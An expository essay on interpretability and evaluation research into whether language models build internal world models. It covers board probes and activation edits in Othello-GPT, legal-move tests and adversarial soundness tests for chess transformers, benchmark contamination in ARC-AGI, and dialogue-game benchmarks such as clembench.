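The linear probe for black and white was 74 per cent accurate, worse than the 81 per cent achieved by a method that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network represents the board. Empty squares account for much of that 81 per cent, and on occupied squares alone the method scores 65 per cent. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed nearly all of the gap between 81 per cent and perfect accuracy, which means that the network's activity contains the effect of the flips in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

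The shares are approximate. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did, which probably lowers the probes' accuracy. But a floor that included a rule of thumb for flips would be higher, which would reduce the shares.

### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues chose one square in a position and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to the other colour. They repeated the edit at each layer from a middle one to the last, because later layers otherwise draw on unedited activity and partly undo the change. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

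The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that can arise in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that no legal game can reach. The unreachable positions are the better test because the network could not have matched them to a game it had memorized.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction to the network's activity. A linear probe's weights for "mine" on a square supply the direction, which turns that square from yours to mine. Flipping a square this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

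Edits can also show which squares matter for a prediction. Li and colleagues found that in the network trained on random games, a predicted move depended almost entirely on the squares that made it legal. In the network trained on championship games, it also depended on many other squares, as one would expect from a model of players trying to win.

This is much stronger evidence than anything from the 2020 chess experiment, though Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed to match. The results show that the network's predictions depend on its internal representation of the board, but not how it computes that representation or whether it always uses it.

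### One board or many local rules

Researchers disagree about what the probes have found. The network may keep one coherent board, update it after each move and derive the legal moves from it. Or it may have learned many local rules, each concerning a few squares, which together give good predictions. Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued for the second view in a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*.

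The edits are the main evidence for a board, and Lee and colleagues have added to that evidence. Ordinary linear probes amount to 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of square and label. Lee and colleagues rebuilt them from a code for each square, a code for each label that all the squares share, and a rule for combining the two. Their probe was 99 per cent accurate, and they used it to edit several squares at once with almost no errors. The compression is modest, because their scheme needed 52 numbers per square and 64 would be enough to imitate any set of linear probes. The square codes also mirror the layout of the board, which is better evidence of structure than the compression.

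Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network sometimes predicts legal moves without deriving them from the board. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. If the network derived its moves from the board, the probes should have the squares right first. From about the thirtieth move, however, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer, and this happened more often as the game went on. It still happened when the researchers checked only the squares that made the moves legal.

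Othello-GPT still uses its internal board in the second half of the game, where edits to that board cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network could also use a shortcut late in the game, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs around it, because an empty square is then more likely to be a legal move. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg conclude that the network has an internal world model and also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics", so the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

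Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the local rules directly. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether a certain square is empty. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

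For each playable square, the researchers then chose one line of discs that would make a move there legal, and disabled the neurons that the trees had linked to that line. The probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent in control positions, where a different line made the same move legal. The neurons do roughly what the trees describe, but they can't be the whole mechanism, since the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability without them.

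A network can have rule-like neurons and also represent the board. Othello's legality rule is a list of local patterns, each consisting of an empty square, then one or more opposing discs in a line, then a disc of one's own. Counting every playable square, direction and length gives 960 patterns. A network with one neuron for each pattern would apply the rule perfectly if those neurons had an accurate representation of the board to work on. Singh and colleagues found most of the rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6, after the layers that build the board, which fits a network that first works out the board and then applies the rule to it.

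Rules that build the board incorrectly would be a bigger problem for the first view. Singh and colleagues retell an example from Lin's group, in which one neuron in an early layer pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It does this regardless of who owns those discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it. The network seems to assemble its board from many such imperfect rules, yet it gets about 99% of squares right.

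The board is least reliable near the end. Nanda and colleagues found that the accuracy of their probes drops there, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability of illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. (Garg's 99.94 per cent counts only the top prediction, so the two results are consistent.)

Cao and colleagues also studied how illegal moves affect the network's activity. They looked at three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing a disc that traps nothing, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish all three from legal moves and from one another. The team then built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how much the activity changes from one move to the next, and gives a move a high score if these changes become unusually small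 after it. The detector scores a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This rose to 75 per cent when they applied the detector to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into separate features.

A disc on an occupied square is the easiest violation to spot in a list of moves, because the same token appears twice. But the detector was worse at finding these (60 per cent) than discs that trap nothing (76 per cent), so it is probably responding to more than odd-looking input. An illegal move should disturb the network's activity if every move updates a board, but it might disturb a collection of local rules just as much. Cao and colleagues leave tests of cause and effect to later work.

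### Two rule sets in one network

A network that learns two games has to keep their rules separate, which makes it easier to distinguish the board from the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks the same size as Othello-GPT on pairs of games. One variant follows the rules of Othello, except that only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the input does not identify the game.

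The network used largely the same internal representation of the board for both games. When the researchers edited the board in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other, the edits worked nearly as well as with the matching probe. The difference lay in a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 that carries information about which game is in progress. When the researchers disabled this circuit, 96.4 per cent of the probability was still on legal moves, but the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

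The network does not always track both boards. In another variant, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, and random games of it soon stop looking like Othello. When a long sequence happened to be legal in both games, probes in layer 5 read the Othello board with 99 per cent accuracy but the variant's board with only 67 per cent. Tracking the second board in such cases would have done almost nothing to improve the network's predictions during training.

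Chawla and colleagues also paired Othello with a copy in which every square had a different token. The directions for the two boards looked unrelated until the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, which raised their similarity to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Random directions rotated to fit in the same way reached 0.68.

Together, the experiments suggest that the network builds and uses a shared representation of the board through local rules, with shortcuts becoming more common late in the game. This representation is more coherent than the process that produces it.

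### From Othello-GPT to general language models

The result does not depend on one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which are far larger than Othello-GPT. Every model trained on the full set of random games had an error rate below 0.1 per cent. Models trained on 20,000 games, with no earlier training on text, had error rates between 24 and 38 per cent.

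Pretraining on ordinary text often raised the models' error rates. On the full championship set, GPT-2's error rate was 13.6 per cent with pretraining and 5.6 per cent without it, although Mistral did slightly better with pretraining. All the models had trouble producing two moves in a row. Without pretraining, GPT-2's error rate on championship games rose from 5.6 per cent for one move to 28.1 per cent for two, much more than it would have if errors on the two moves were independent.

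Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models by rotating one model's activity to fit another's. They found similarities between 69 and 97 per cent and regard this as more direct evidence of a learned board than probes provide. It looks weaker to me because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and still made many illegal moves, and two models can be similar in ways unrelated to the board. The random baseline in *MetaOthello* comes from a different set-up, but it shows how much similarity rotation alone can create.

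Othello-GPT refutes the general claim that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn nothing but surface statistics. It built and used a representation of the board, which its training data never mentioned. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The network processed over a billion moves, all from Othello, and the moves were random, so the rules were the only thing to learn. A general language model is trained on a few game records among a vast amount of other text, and most of those records come from people who were playing to win. Even the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games represented the board much less accurately, and nonlinear probes mislabelled at least 9.4 per cent of squares.

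Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems will have at most "local" world models, which work in some contexts and not in others. Most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models showed no causal link between the board that could be read from the network and the moves it predicted, so the Othello result may not extend even to other board games.

Probing also requires the researcher to know what to look for. In Othello, the true state of the board was known after every move, yet it still took a second team to find labels that matched how the network represented it. Linear probes using the wrong labels had found little sign of a board. Someone who probes a general model for beliefs about prisons has no known answers to check against and no obvious choice of labels, so a failed probe would be weak evidence that the model lacks those beliefs.

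A successful probe can also mislead. Garg applied the same kind of baseline to published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activity of a chatbot, Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but a classifier that used only the wording of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent. Probes for the locations of places around the world passed the test, achieving 70 to 77 per cent of the possible improvement over a baseline that used only the spelling of the names.

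## Chess in move notation: legal moves and knowledge of the rules

Feldman and Bucchiarone could check only whether each type of piece moved correctly, because a prompt such as "In move 20" gives no board position. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on complete games. Every test prompt contained all the moves so far, so whether an answer was legal depended on the whole board.

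### Half a move as a question

In their notation, as in Balogh and Jelasity's, a move is two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The opening moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 involve two pawns and a knight, but the notation doesn't show which pieces moved. An experimenter can give the model only the starting square of a move and let it complete the move.

Toshniwal and colleagues give this example: e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1. Each player has made three moves, and the final f1 starts White's fourth. The piece on f1 is a bishop, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model predicts g2 as the next token, the move is diagonal, as a bishop's must be, but a white pawn occupies that square. If it predicts g1, it has probably misidentified the piece, since bishops can't move sideways.

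A prompt like this can't be used to ask where a piece stands now. To allow this, the researchers inserted the piece's letter before randomly chosen training moves, so that g1f3 sometimes appeared as N g1f3. A test prompt could then end in N, and the model had to supply the square of a knight that could move. This gave four tasks, shown here for the same position, in which the player's actual next move was f1b5.

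| Task | The prompt ends with | Example | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Actual | the starting square of the move actually played | f1 | e2, d3, c4, b5, a6 |
| End-Other | the starting square of another piece that could move | f3 | d2, e5, g1, g5, h4 |
| Start-Actual | the letter of the piece actually moved | B | c1, f1 |
| Start-Other | the letter of another piece type that could move | N | b1, f3 |

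The researchers trained models on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games from a collection of high-quality play. They tested the models on 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a new game, counting each player's moves separately. They left out pawn moves as too simple. The table gives the percentage of legal answers. The models in the last two rows had piece letters in their training data.

| Task | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
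|---|---|---|---|
| End-Actual | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| End-Other | 65.5 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Start-Actual | 91.3 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Start-Other | 89.3 | 98.6 | 99.6 |

With enough games, the model nearly always located the pieces and usually moved them legally. These scores slightly overstate its ability to play legally, because the prompt had already chosen a piece that could move.

The model did worse when the prompt named a piece that the player had not moved (End-Other) than when it named the piece the player did move (End-Actual). A piece the player left alone often has only pointless moves available, and the model had trained on players who moved with a purpose. If the model worked out legality from the position alone, the purpose of a move would not matter. But part of the gap arises simply because the End-Other prompts named the king 318 times and the End-Actual prompts only 130 times,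 and the king is the hardest piece to move legally.

Some kinds of error also fell more sharply than others as the number of training games grew. With 15,000 training games, 168 of the 1,000 End-Actual answers moved a piece in a way that its type never moves. With 200,000 games, only one did. Moves through a blocking piece fell from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 12. To avoid the last two kinds of error, a model has to take account of several pieces at once, so a list of how each piece moves, which could have produced most of the 2020 results, would not be enough.

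The model trained on 200,000 games averaged 91.9 per cent on the End-Other task, in which the prompt names a piece other than the king. It never exposed its king to check in the 619 positions where the king was not already in check, but it failed in 16 of the 33 positions where the king was in check and another piece had to deal with it.

### More training games and nearly perfect averages

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million games from Lichess, 80 times as many as in Toshniwal's largest set. The networks learned ordinary chess notation one character at a time. The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time, and the 16-layer network 99.8 per cent. In a random sample of 100 games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the networks were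 not replaying stored games.

Karvonen also found a representation of the board inside these networks, using the same kind of linear probe that had worked on Othello-GPT. The best probe labelled 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. To test whether the larger network used this representation, he edited its internal activity to erase the piece it was about to move, then sampled new moves. When checked against a board without that piece, 92.0 per cent of the edited network's moves were legal, compared with 40.5 per cent of the unedited network's moves.

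An edit that merely discouraged one move could have produced much of that rise. But only 85.4 per cent of the edited network's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only with the piece gone. Some of these moves landed on the square it had occupied. The edit had changed which squares the network treated as empty, though it also blurred the positions of other pieces.

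### What an average of 99.9 per cent leaves out

Small error rates add up over a game. If each move a model makes is legal with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it makes *n* legal moves in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. Games in Toshniwal's collection last about 75 moves.

| Legal moves | 75-move games with no illegal move |
|---|---|
| 99.0% | 47% |
| 99.6% | 74% |
| 99.8% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

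(The table assumes that the model makes the moves for both sides. A model that played only one side at 99.9 per cent would get through about 96 per cent of games.)

The calculation is only a rough guide because errors are not independent. Two models could each make legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time, with one erring at random and the other always making an illegal move in one kind of position that comes up once in every 1,000 moves. An opponent who knows how to reach that kind of position can beat the second model every time.

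Ordinary chess positions rarely test whether a model can respond to check. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compared 500 familiar positions with 500 in which the pieces were placed at random. The side to move was in check in 0.4 per cent of the familiar positions and 54.0 per cent of the random ones. Mishandling every check would therefore lower a model's score on the familiar set by less than half a percentage point. On the random set, general-purpose models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9 per cent (GPT-5) to 99.3 per cent (GPT-3.5) of the positions with a check, and in 0.9 to 87.8 per cent of the others.

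Unfamiliar games also make it harder to track the board, even for networks trained only for that task. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. Their four largest networks got between 99.95 and 99.99 per cent of positions exactly right on new human games, but between 96.60 and 99.03 per cent on games of the same length with randomly chosen legal moves.

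Human games and random games follow the same rules, so a network that had fully learned those rules would do equally well on both. When the random games ran to their natural end, one of the four networks fell to 61.19 per cent, although it had come second on the shorter random games. A high score on human games did not reveal the weaker results on random games or the drop on longer ones.

### Two move orders, one position

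Vafa and colleagues proposed tests that go beyond the next move. They start from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in formal language theory, which implies that, for rules with a finite number of states, two sequences lead to equivalent states exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. A model that has recovered the rules should therefore predict the same set of legal continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different sets after sequences that lead to different states.

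In chess, e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 and g1f3 e7e5 e2e4 reach the same position with Black to move. A counter used for declaring draws differs by one, but that doesn't matter here. If a model gives reasonable probabilities to b8c6 followed by f1b5 after the first sequence, but gives f1b5 almost none after the second, it has failed to treat the two sequences as leading to the same position.

After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, White has moved a knight, and after e2e4 e7e5 f1c4, a bishop, but Black has the same 29 legal replies in both positions. A test of the next move alone therefore cannot show whether a model distinguishes them. Testing a continuation of two moves can show this, because after b8c6, White can play f3g5 only if the knight is on f3.

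To turn this into scores, Vafa and colleagues say in their main tests that a model "accepts" a continuation if it assigns every token in it a probability above 1 per cent.

The compression score is an average over many pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. For each pair, the model samples 30 continuations of one sequence. The pair scores 1 if the model also accepts all 30 after the other sequence, and 0 otherwise.

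For the distinction scores, they took sequences *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to different states. The true boundary *B* consists of the shortest continuations that are legal after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂, such as b8c6 f3g5 in the example above. The model's boundary *B*ₘ consists of the shortest continuations that it accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. Two scores compare them:

- recall = the share of *B* that the model accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂
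- precision = the share of *B*ₘ that really is legal after *s*₁ and illegal after *s*₂

Low recall means the model misses real differences between states, and low precision means it draws distinctions in the wrong places. Vafa and colleagues estimated both from samples because the full boundaries are too large to list.

They applied the scores to the two versions of Othello-GPT and to their own models of taxi routes in Manhattan. A perfect model would score 1 throughout.

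| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose legal turns nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the new scores measured differences that the legal-move rate did not. Random data gave better results than purposeful data in both domains.

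The scores were also consistent with the results of a practical test. Vafa and colleagues let the Othello models play, but sometimes replaced a model's move with another legal move chosen at random. For the championship model, the share of games with no illegal move fell from 100 per cent to 66 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of moves, and to 5 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. For the model trained on random games, the share stayed at 97 per cent or above even when they replaced half the moves.

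### What the compression score measures

The compression score is hard to interpret because it depends on the probability threshold, which has no natural value. For the taxi model trained on random routes, compression was 0.16 with a threshold of 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raised compression to 0.99 but reduced recall to 0.11.

A model that predicts human moves may also be right to expect different continuations from the same position, depending on the moves that led to it. When Black answers g1f3 with e7e5, White's knight can take the pawn without losing anything in return, and e2e4 passes up the chance. Both moves suggest weak players, while the usual order, e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, reaches the same position and does not. Karvonen's networks estimated the players' skill from the moves, and a probe could tell strong players from weak ones with about 90 per cent accuracy.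 The championship model's score of 0.00 could come partly from predictions that depend on the order of moves in this way, but they would not explain its illegal moves after a detour.

Beckmann and colleagues found a further problem when they examined the internal activity of the taxi model trained on random routes. In all 146 pairs of routes they studied that ended at the same intersection, this activity indicated the correct intersection after both routes, even though 94 pairs had failed the compression test. The failures arose later, as the model followed long and unusual continuations. When they kept the routes fixed but moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score in this model therefore reflected difficulty with the continuations rather than confusion about where the two routes had led.

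Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, avoid the threshold by comparing positions instead of probabilities. They compare the legal moves in the position a language model produces with those in the true position, so a mistake is weighted by how much it changes the players' legal moves. They too found that models had trouble keeping a coherent board over long sequences.

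### Opponents that look for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity set a stricter standard, soundness, which needs no threshold because it concerns only the move the model picks. A model is unsound if it picks an illegal move after even one legal sequence, but failing to find such a case is very weak evidence that the model is sound.

The study covered 24 models with a GPT-2 design, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets held 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The others held 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish and 16 million human games from Lichess. The first training method was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second taught the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal choices. The other two each combined one of these methods with a board probe trained together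 with the model.

In each test, the model played Black after an opening of ten moves taken from its own training data. White was a program that made only legal moves, and the researchers tried five ways of choosing them. The strongest looks one step ahead. For each legal move *a*, it finds the illegal reply *b* to which the model would give the highest probability, and then plays the move for which that probability is greatest:

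*a*\* = the legal *a* that maximizes max *M*(*b* | *sa*), over all *b* not in *W*(*sa*)

Here *M*(*b* | *sa*) is the model's probability for *b* after the sequence *s* followed by *a*. Suppose White has three legal moves, and the most probable illegal reply to each has a probability of 2, 5 and 30 per cent, respectively. The program plays the third move, even if that move loses a queen.

The table shows how often each opponent brought about an error in 1,000 games against two models trained by the standard method. (Some of the Lichess figures are approximate, because they are calculated from rounded differences.)

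| How White chooses | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|
| Move that most invites an illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% |
| Legal move at random | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Move that most confuses the board probe | 54.1% | about 6% |
| Move the model considers least likely | 51.6% | about 7% |
| Move the model considers most likely | 17.2% | 28.7% |

On ordinary test games, these two models made legal moves 99.86 and 99.85 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity also built 24 models on the newer LLaMA design, and all of them were unsound, like the first 24.

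In the figure of 97.2 per cent, Balogh and Jelasity count ending the game too early (a false ending) as an error, along with illegal moves. The strongest opponent caused the model trained on random games to make an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games and a false ending in 50.2 per cent. A false ending is a mistake for this model, since every game in its training data ended according to the rules. It is less clearly a mistake for the Lichess model, because about 70 per cent of Lichess games stop early, usually by resignation, which is legal. When White played the Lichess model's own top-ranked moves, 21.2 per cent of games ended falsely and only 3.0 per cent ended with an illegal move.

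Some failures of other models have more to do with game length than with the rules. No training game lasted more than 150 moves, and many models broke down suddenly beyond that point. The standard model trained on 10 million random games failed sooner, lasting about 51 moves on average after the opening against the strongest opponent.

### Random games or expert games

The Lichess model looks much sounder than the one trained on random games, which seems to contradict the results from Othello and Manhattan. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model did well because its moves kept leading to familiar positions, so they began its games with random legal moves instead of human openings.

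| Opening | Strongest opponent succeeds | Random opponent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | about 39% | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

When games began with 60 random moves, the model made an illegal move in almost half of them, even against an opponent with no plan. A program that has the rules can work out the legal moves from such a position as easily as from an ordinary one. The model's success in ordinary games had depended heavily on the positions being ordinary.

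Even so, the strongest opponent succeeded less often than it had against the model trained on random games. One likely reason is that the models spread their probability differently. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a perfect predictor of random play would give each of them about 3 per cent, and an illegal move would need only slightly more than that to be chosen. A model of human play may give 40 per cent to one sensible move, and an illegal move would have to exceed that. Choosing the most probable move therefore makes illegal moves less likely when a model concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, whether or not it has learned the rules well.

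Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves to which each model gave a probability of at least 1 per cent with the full set of legal moves. The models trained on random games matched the legal moves more closely than those trained on expert games. As in Othello, random games teach a model which moves are possible, while expert games teach it a narrower habit of play that is reliable in the positions experts reach. More data of either kind helped. Training that rewarded all legal moves equally also made the models last longer, but the strongest opponent still beat the model trained on 10 million random games 99.2 per cent of the time.

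### A correct board that does not prevent illegal moves

When Balogh and Jelasity trained a probe together with a model on 10 million random games, the probe recovered the board position almost perfectly. But the model's soundness hardly changed, and the strongest opponent still succeeded in 97.6 per cent of games.

Misleading the probe was a fairly weak attack. The opponent that tried this made the probe less accurate, but against the models trained on random games it caused an error less often than an opponent playing at random. Without the false endings, it did better than the random opponent against 11 of these 12 models, but worse than the strongest opponent against all of them. Only 14.4 per cent of the illegal moves it drew from the standard model trained on 10 million random games were legal on the probe's mistaken board. In most of the other cases, the network made the illegal move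 even though it contained good enough information to rule it out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude, mainly from these results, that the probes' board had no causal role in most of their models.

This conflicts with Karvonen's edits, which changed the moves of networks with a similar design. The results may differ because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, after nearly all the network's computation, while Karvonen's 16-layer network represented the board accurately by layer 12. A network could use its board in the middle layers and leave an unused copy at the end. Balogh and Jelasity also labelled pieces as black or white, while Karvonen, following the Othello work, labelled them as belonging to the player to move or the opponent.

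Another of their arguments is weaker than it appears. They found that the changes that would improve the probe's output and those that would improve the predicted move pointed in almost unrelated directions. But the activity they examined has 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to unrelated. Their results are good evidence that the board represented in the last layer does not control the moves. They would have to edit the earlier layers to show that no board represented there does either.

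### People make mistakes too

A reasonable objection to the test of soundness is that no human player would pass it. A person following 75 moves from a list, without seeing a board, would sometimes lose track of a bishop, but nobody would conclude that the person did not know how bishops move. The test is also lopsided because the strongest opponent can read the model's probabilities before choosing its move, which is impossible against a human player. Balogh and Jelasity did not try their positions on people, so the study cannot show whether a club player would do better.

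The objection relies on a distinction between knowing the rules and keeping track of the position, and there is some evidence that this distinction applies to networks. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network that receives the current position as input, so it does not have to track the position from the moves. They excluded from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens.

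The network made legal moves in all 1,000 ordinary test positions, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Its moves were legal in 97.2 per cent of positions with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, and in 96.45 per cent of opening positions with the back row shuffled. On boards with as many as 15 white knights, the figure was still 90.2 per cent. Tracking the position is therefore a large part of the difficulty for models that receive only moves. The taxi model had a similar problem, since it had a good map but lost track of its location.

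Errors in tracking the board can't explain all the illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity's jointly trained models represented the board almost perfectly in their last layer and still made illegal moves. Their strongest opponent also caused more errors that involve the rules, such as moving a piece in an impossible direction, than the weaker opponents did. None of these experiments gave the models a chance to recognize an illegal move after being shown the board, as a person usually can.

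### Choosing a standard

How much an illegal move after 60 random moves should count depends on what the model is for. Someone who wants a chess partner needs only a high average rate of legal moves in ordinary games. A short program can reject the occasional illegal move and have the model generate another, so a failure rate of 0.2 per cent makes almost no difference to the player.

A claim that a network has learned the rules of chess requires broader tests. They have to include both sensible and absurd positions, because the rules apply equally to both, and they should report results for rare situations such as check separately. The distinction scores help because they can reveal that the model has confused two positions before it makes an illegal move. Soundness is the right standard where someone would gain from making the model fail and no program can check its output. Average performance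 hardly matters there, because the opponent chooses the positions.

Feldman and Bucchiarone wanted a model to reflect what people have written, and ordinary games are the proper test of that. Positions that nobody reaches are not part of the human record, so a model can succeed at imitating human players without having learned how to play with five knights. But Feldman and Bucchiarone also hoped to question such a model as often as they liked, and a researcher's questions can easily go beyond the training text. The Lichess model gave no sign of when that had happened. It chose moves in the same way after 60 random moves as after a standard opening, and only the checking program showed that more of its moves were illegal after the random ones.

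## Unfamiliar games: fresh puzzles, new rules and withheld rules

Balogh and Jelasity knew exactly which games their chess models had trained on. Outsiders rarely know this about a general-purpose model, which has read countless chess games along with opening manuals, puzzle books and forum arguments about both. When such a model finds a good move, it may have worked the move out, or it may be repeating what someone once wrote about the position. (Textbook economic games, whose standard answers appear in every introductory course, raise the same doubt.)

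Recall suited Feldman and Bucchiarone's purpose, but it becomes a problem when researchers use a game to test whether a model can apply rules, plan or learn something new.

Contamination can affect even a test that nobody has leaked. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this happened to the foundation's earlier puzzles. In these, a player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation kept its test puzzles private. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as digits, without naming the test or saying which colour each digit stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those digits stand for in the ARC puzzles.

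The foundation concludes that ARC material was well represented in the model's training. It believes that developers, on purpose or not, had trained models on so many puzzles of this kind that the private ones were no longer really new. A developer can have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning and repeat the cycle millions of times. The colour key proves only that Gemini knew the format, not how much of the score came from practice, but it suggests that keeping the answers secret is not enough to protect the test.

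Researchers have responded by writing new puzzles for known games, inventing games, and withholding the rules so the player has to discover them.

### A referee for word games

Ordinary tests of language understanding give a model a passage and a question about it. *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) reproduces an item that pairs a passage about Barq's root beer, which the Coca-Cola Company bottles, with the question of whether Barq's is a Pepsi product. A model that remembers who bottles Barq's can answer without reading the passage. Schlangen discusses the objection that such tests do not separate understanding from recall of general knowledge.

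Schlangen proposes dialogue games, which are designed activities with a definite start and finish in which players pursue a set goal mainly through language. The definition is broad enough to cover booking a train ticket. The designer can limit how much outside knowledge a game requires and choose which part of understanding it exercises, such as keeping track of what the other player already knows. Schlangen wants designers to argue explicitly that the game exercises that part of understanding. Without such an argument, a high score shows little more than that the model is good at the game.

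He also repeats an old warning from the philosopher John Haugeland about simplified worlds. SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s, could discuss and move toy blocks so fluently that it seemed to understand language. Haugeland objected that its world of blocks was about as close to a real playroom as a paper plane is to a duck, because the designers had removed everything that would have required understanding.

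Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) turned the proposal into a working test, *clembench*, with five cooperative games. A program called the Game Master explains the rules to the players, checks each reply and passes on only the valid ones. In most of the games, two copies of the same model play together.

One of the games is Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using it or any word on a forbidden list, and a second player tries to guess it. Suppose the word is "river" and the list contains "water", "stream" and "flow". The first player writes that it runs from the mountains to the sea. The Game Master finds no forbidden word and passes the description on, and the second player guesses "road". The first player adds that boats travel on it and that the Nile is one, and the second player guesses "river". The score is 100 divided by the number of guesses, so this pair gets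 50. A pair that guesses wrong three times gets 0.

If the first player had written "a wide stream of water", the Game Master would have rejected the description before the second player received it. The Game Master generally prompts a player again after an invalid reply and abandons the game if the player keeps failing. Chalamalasetti and colleagues report the share of abandoned games separately from the quality of completed ones.

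The separation matters because a single average can give very different players the same score. If abandoned rounds counted as zero, a model that breaks the rules in half its rounds but guesses right the first time in the others would average 50. So would a model that never breaks a rule but always needs two guesses. The first needs to follow instructions better, and the second needs to get better at describing or guessing.

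GPT-4 showed both sorts of weakness in a game of Wordle. In this version, the player gets a clue and has to find a five-letter word. The clue was "display", and GPT-4 guessed "screen", which has six letters, explaining that it had five. Because this broke a rule, the Game Master asked for another word. GPT-4 then guessed "panel" and, after feedback on the letters, "level", which is legal but has little to do with displays.

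The Game Master disregards replies that deviate even slightly from the required format. Some of the abandoned games may therefore have ended because a model struggled with the format rather than the rules. Each quality score applies to the pair, so a low score in Taboo could come from poor descriptions or poor guesses.

Another game tests whether a model keeps track of what it has told its partner. One player answers a travel agent's questions, and between answers the Game Master asks it whether the agent already knows, say, the destination. A guess would often be right, so Chalamalasetti and colleagues score these yes-or-no answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance the same way Garg did for the Othello probes. If guessing would be right half the time, a model with 80 per cent accuracy gets a kappa of 0.6.

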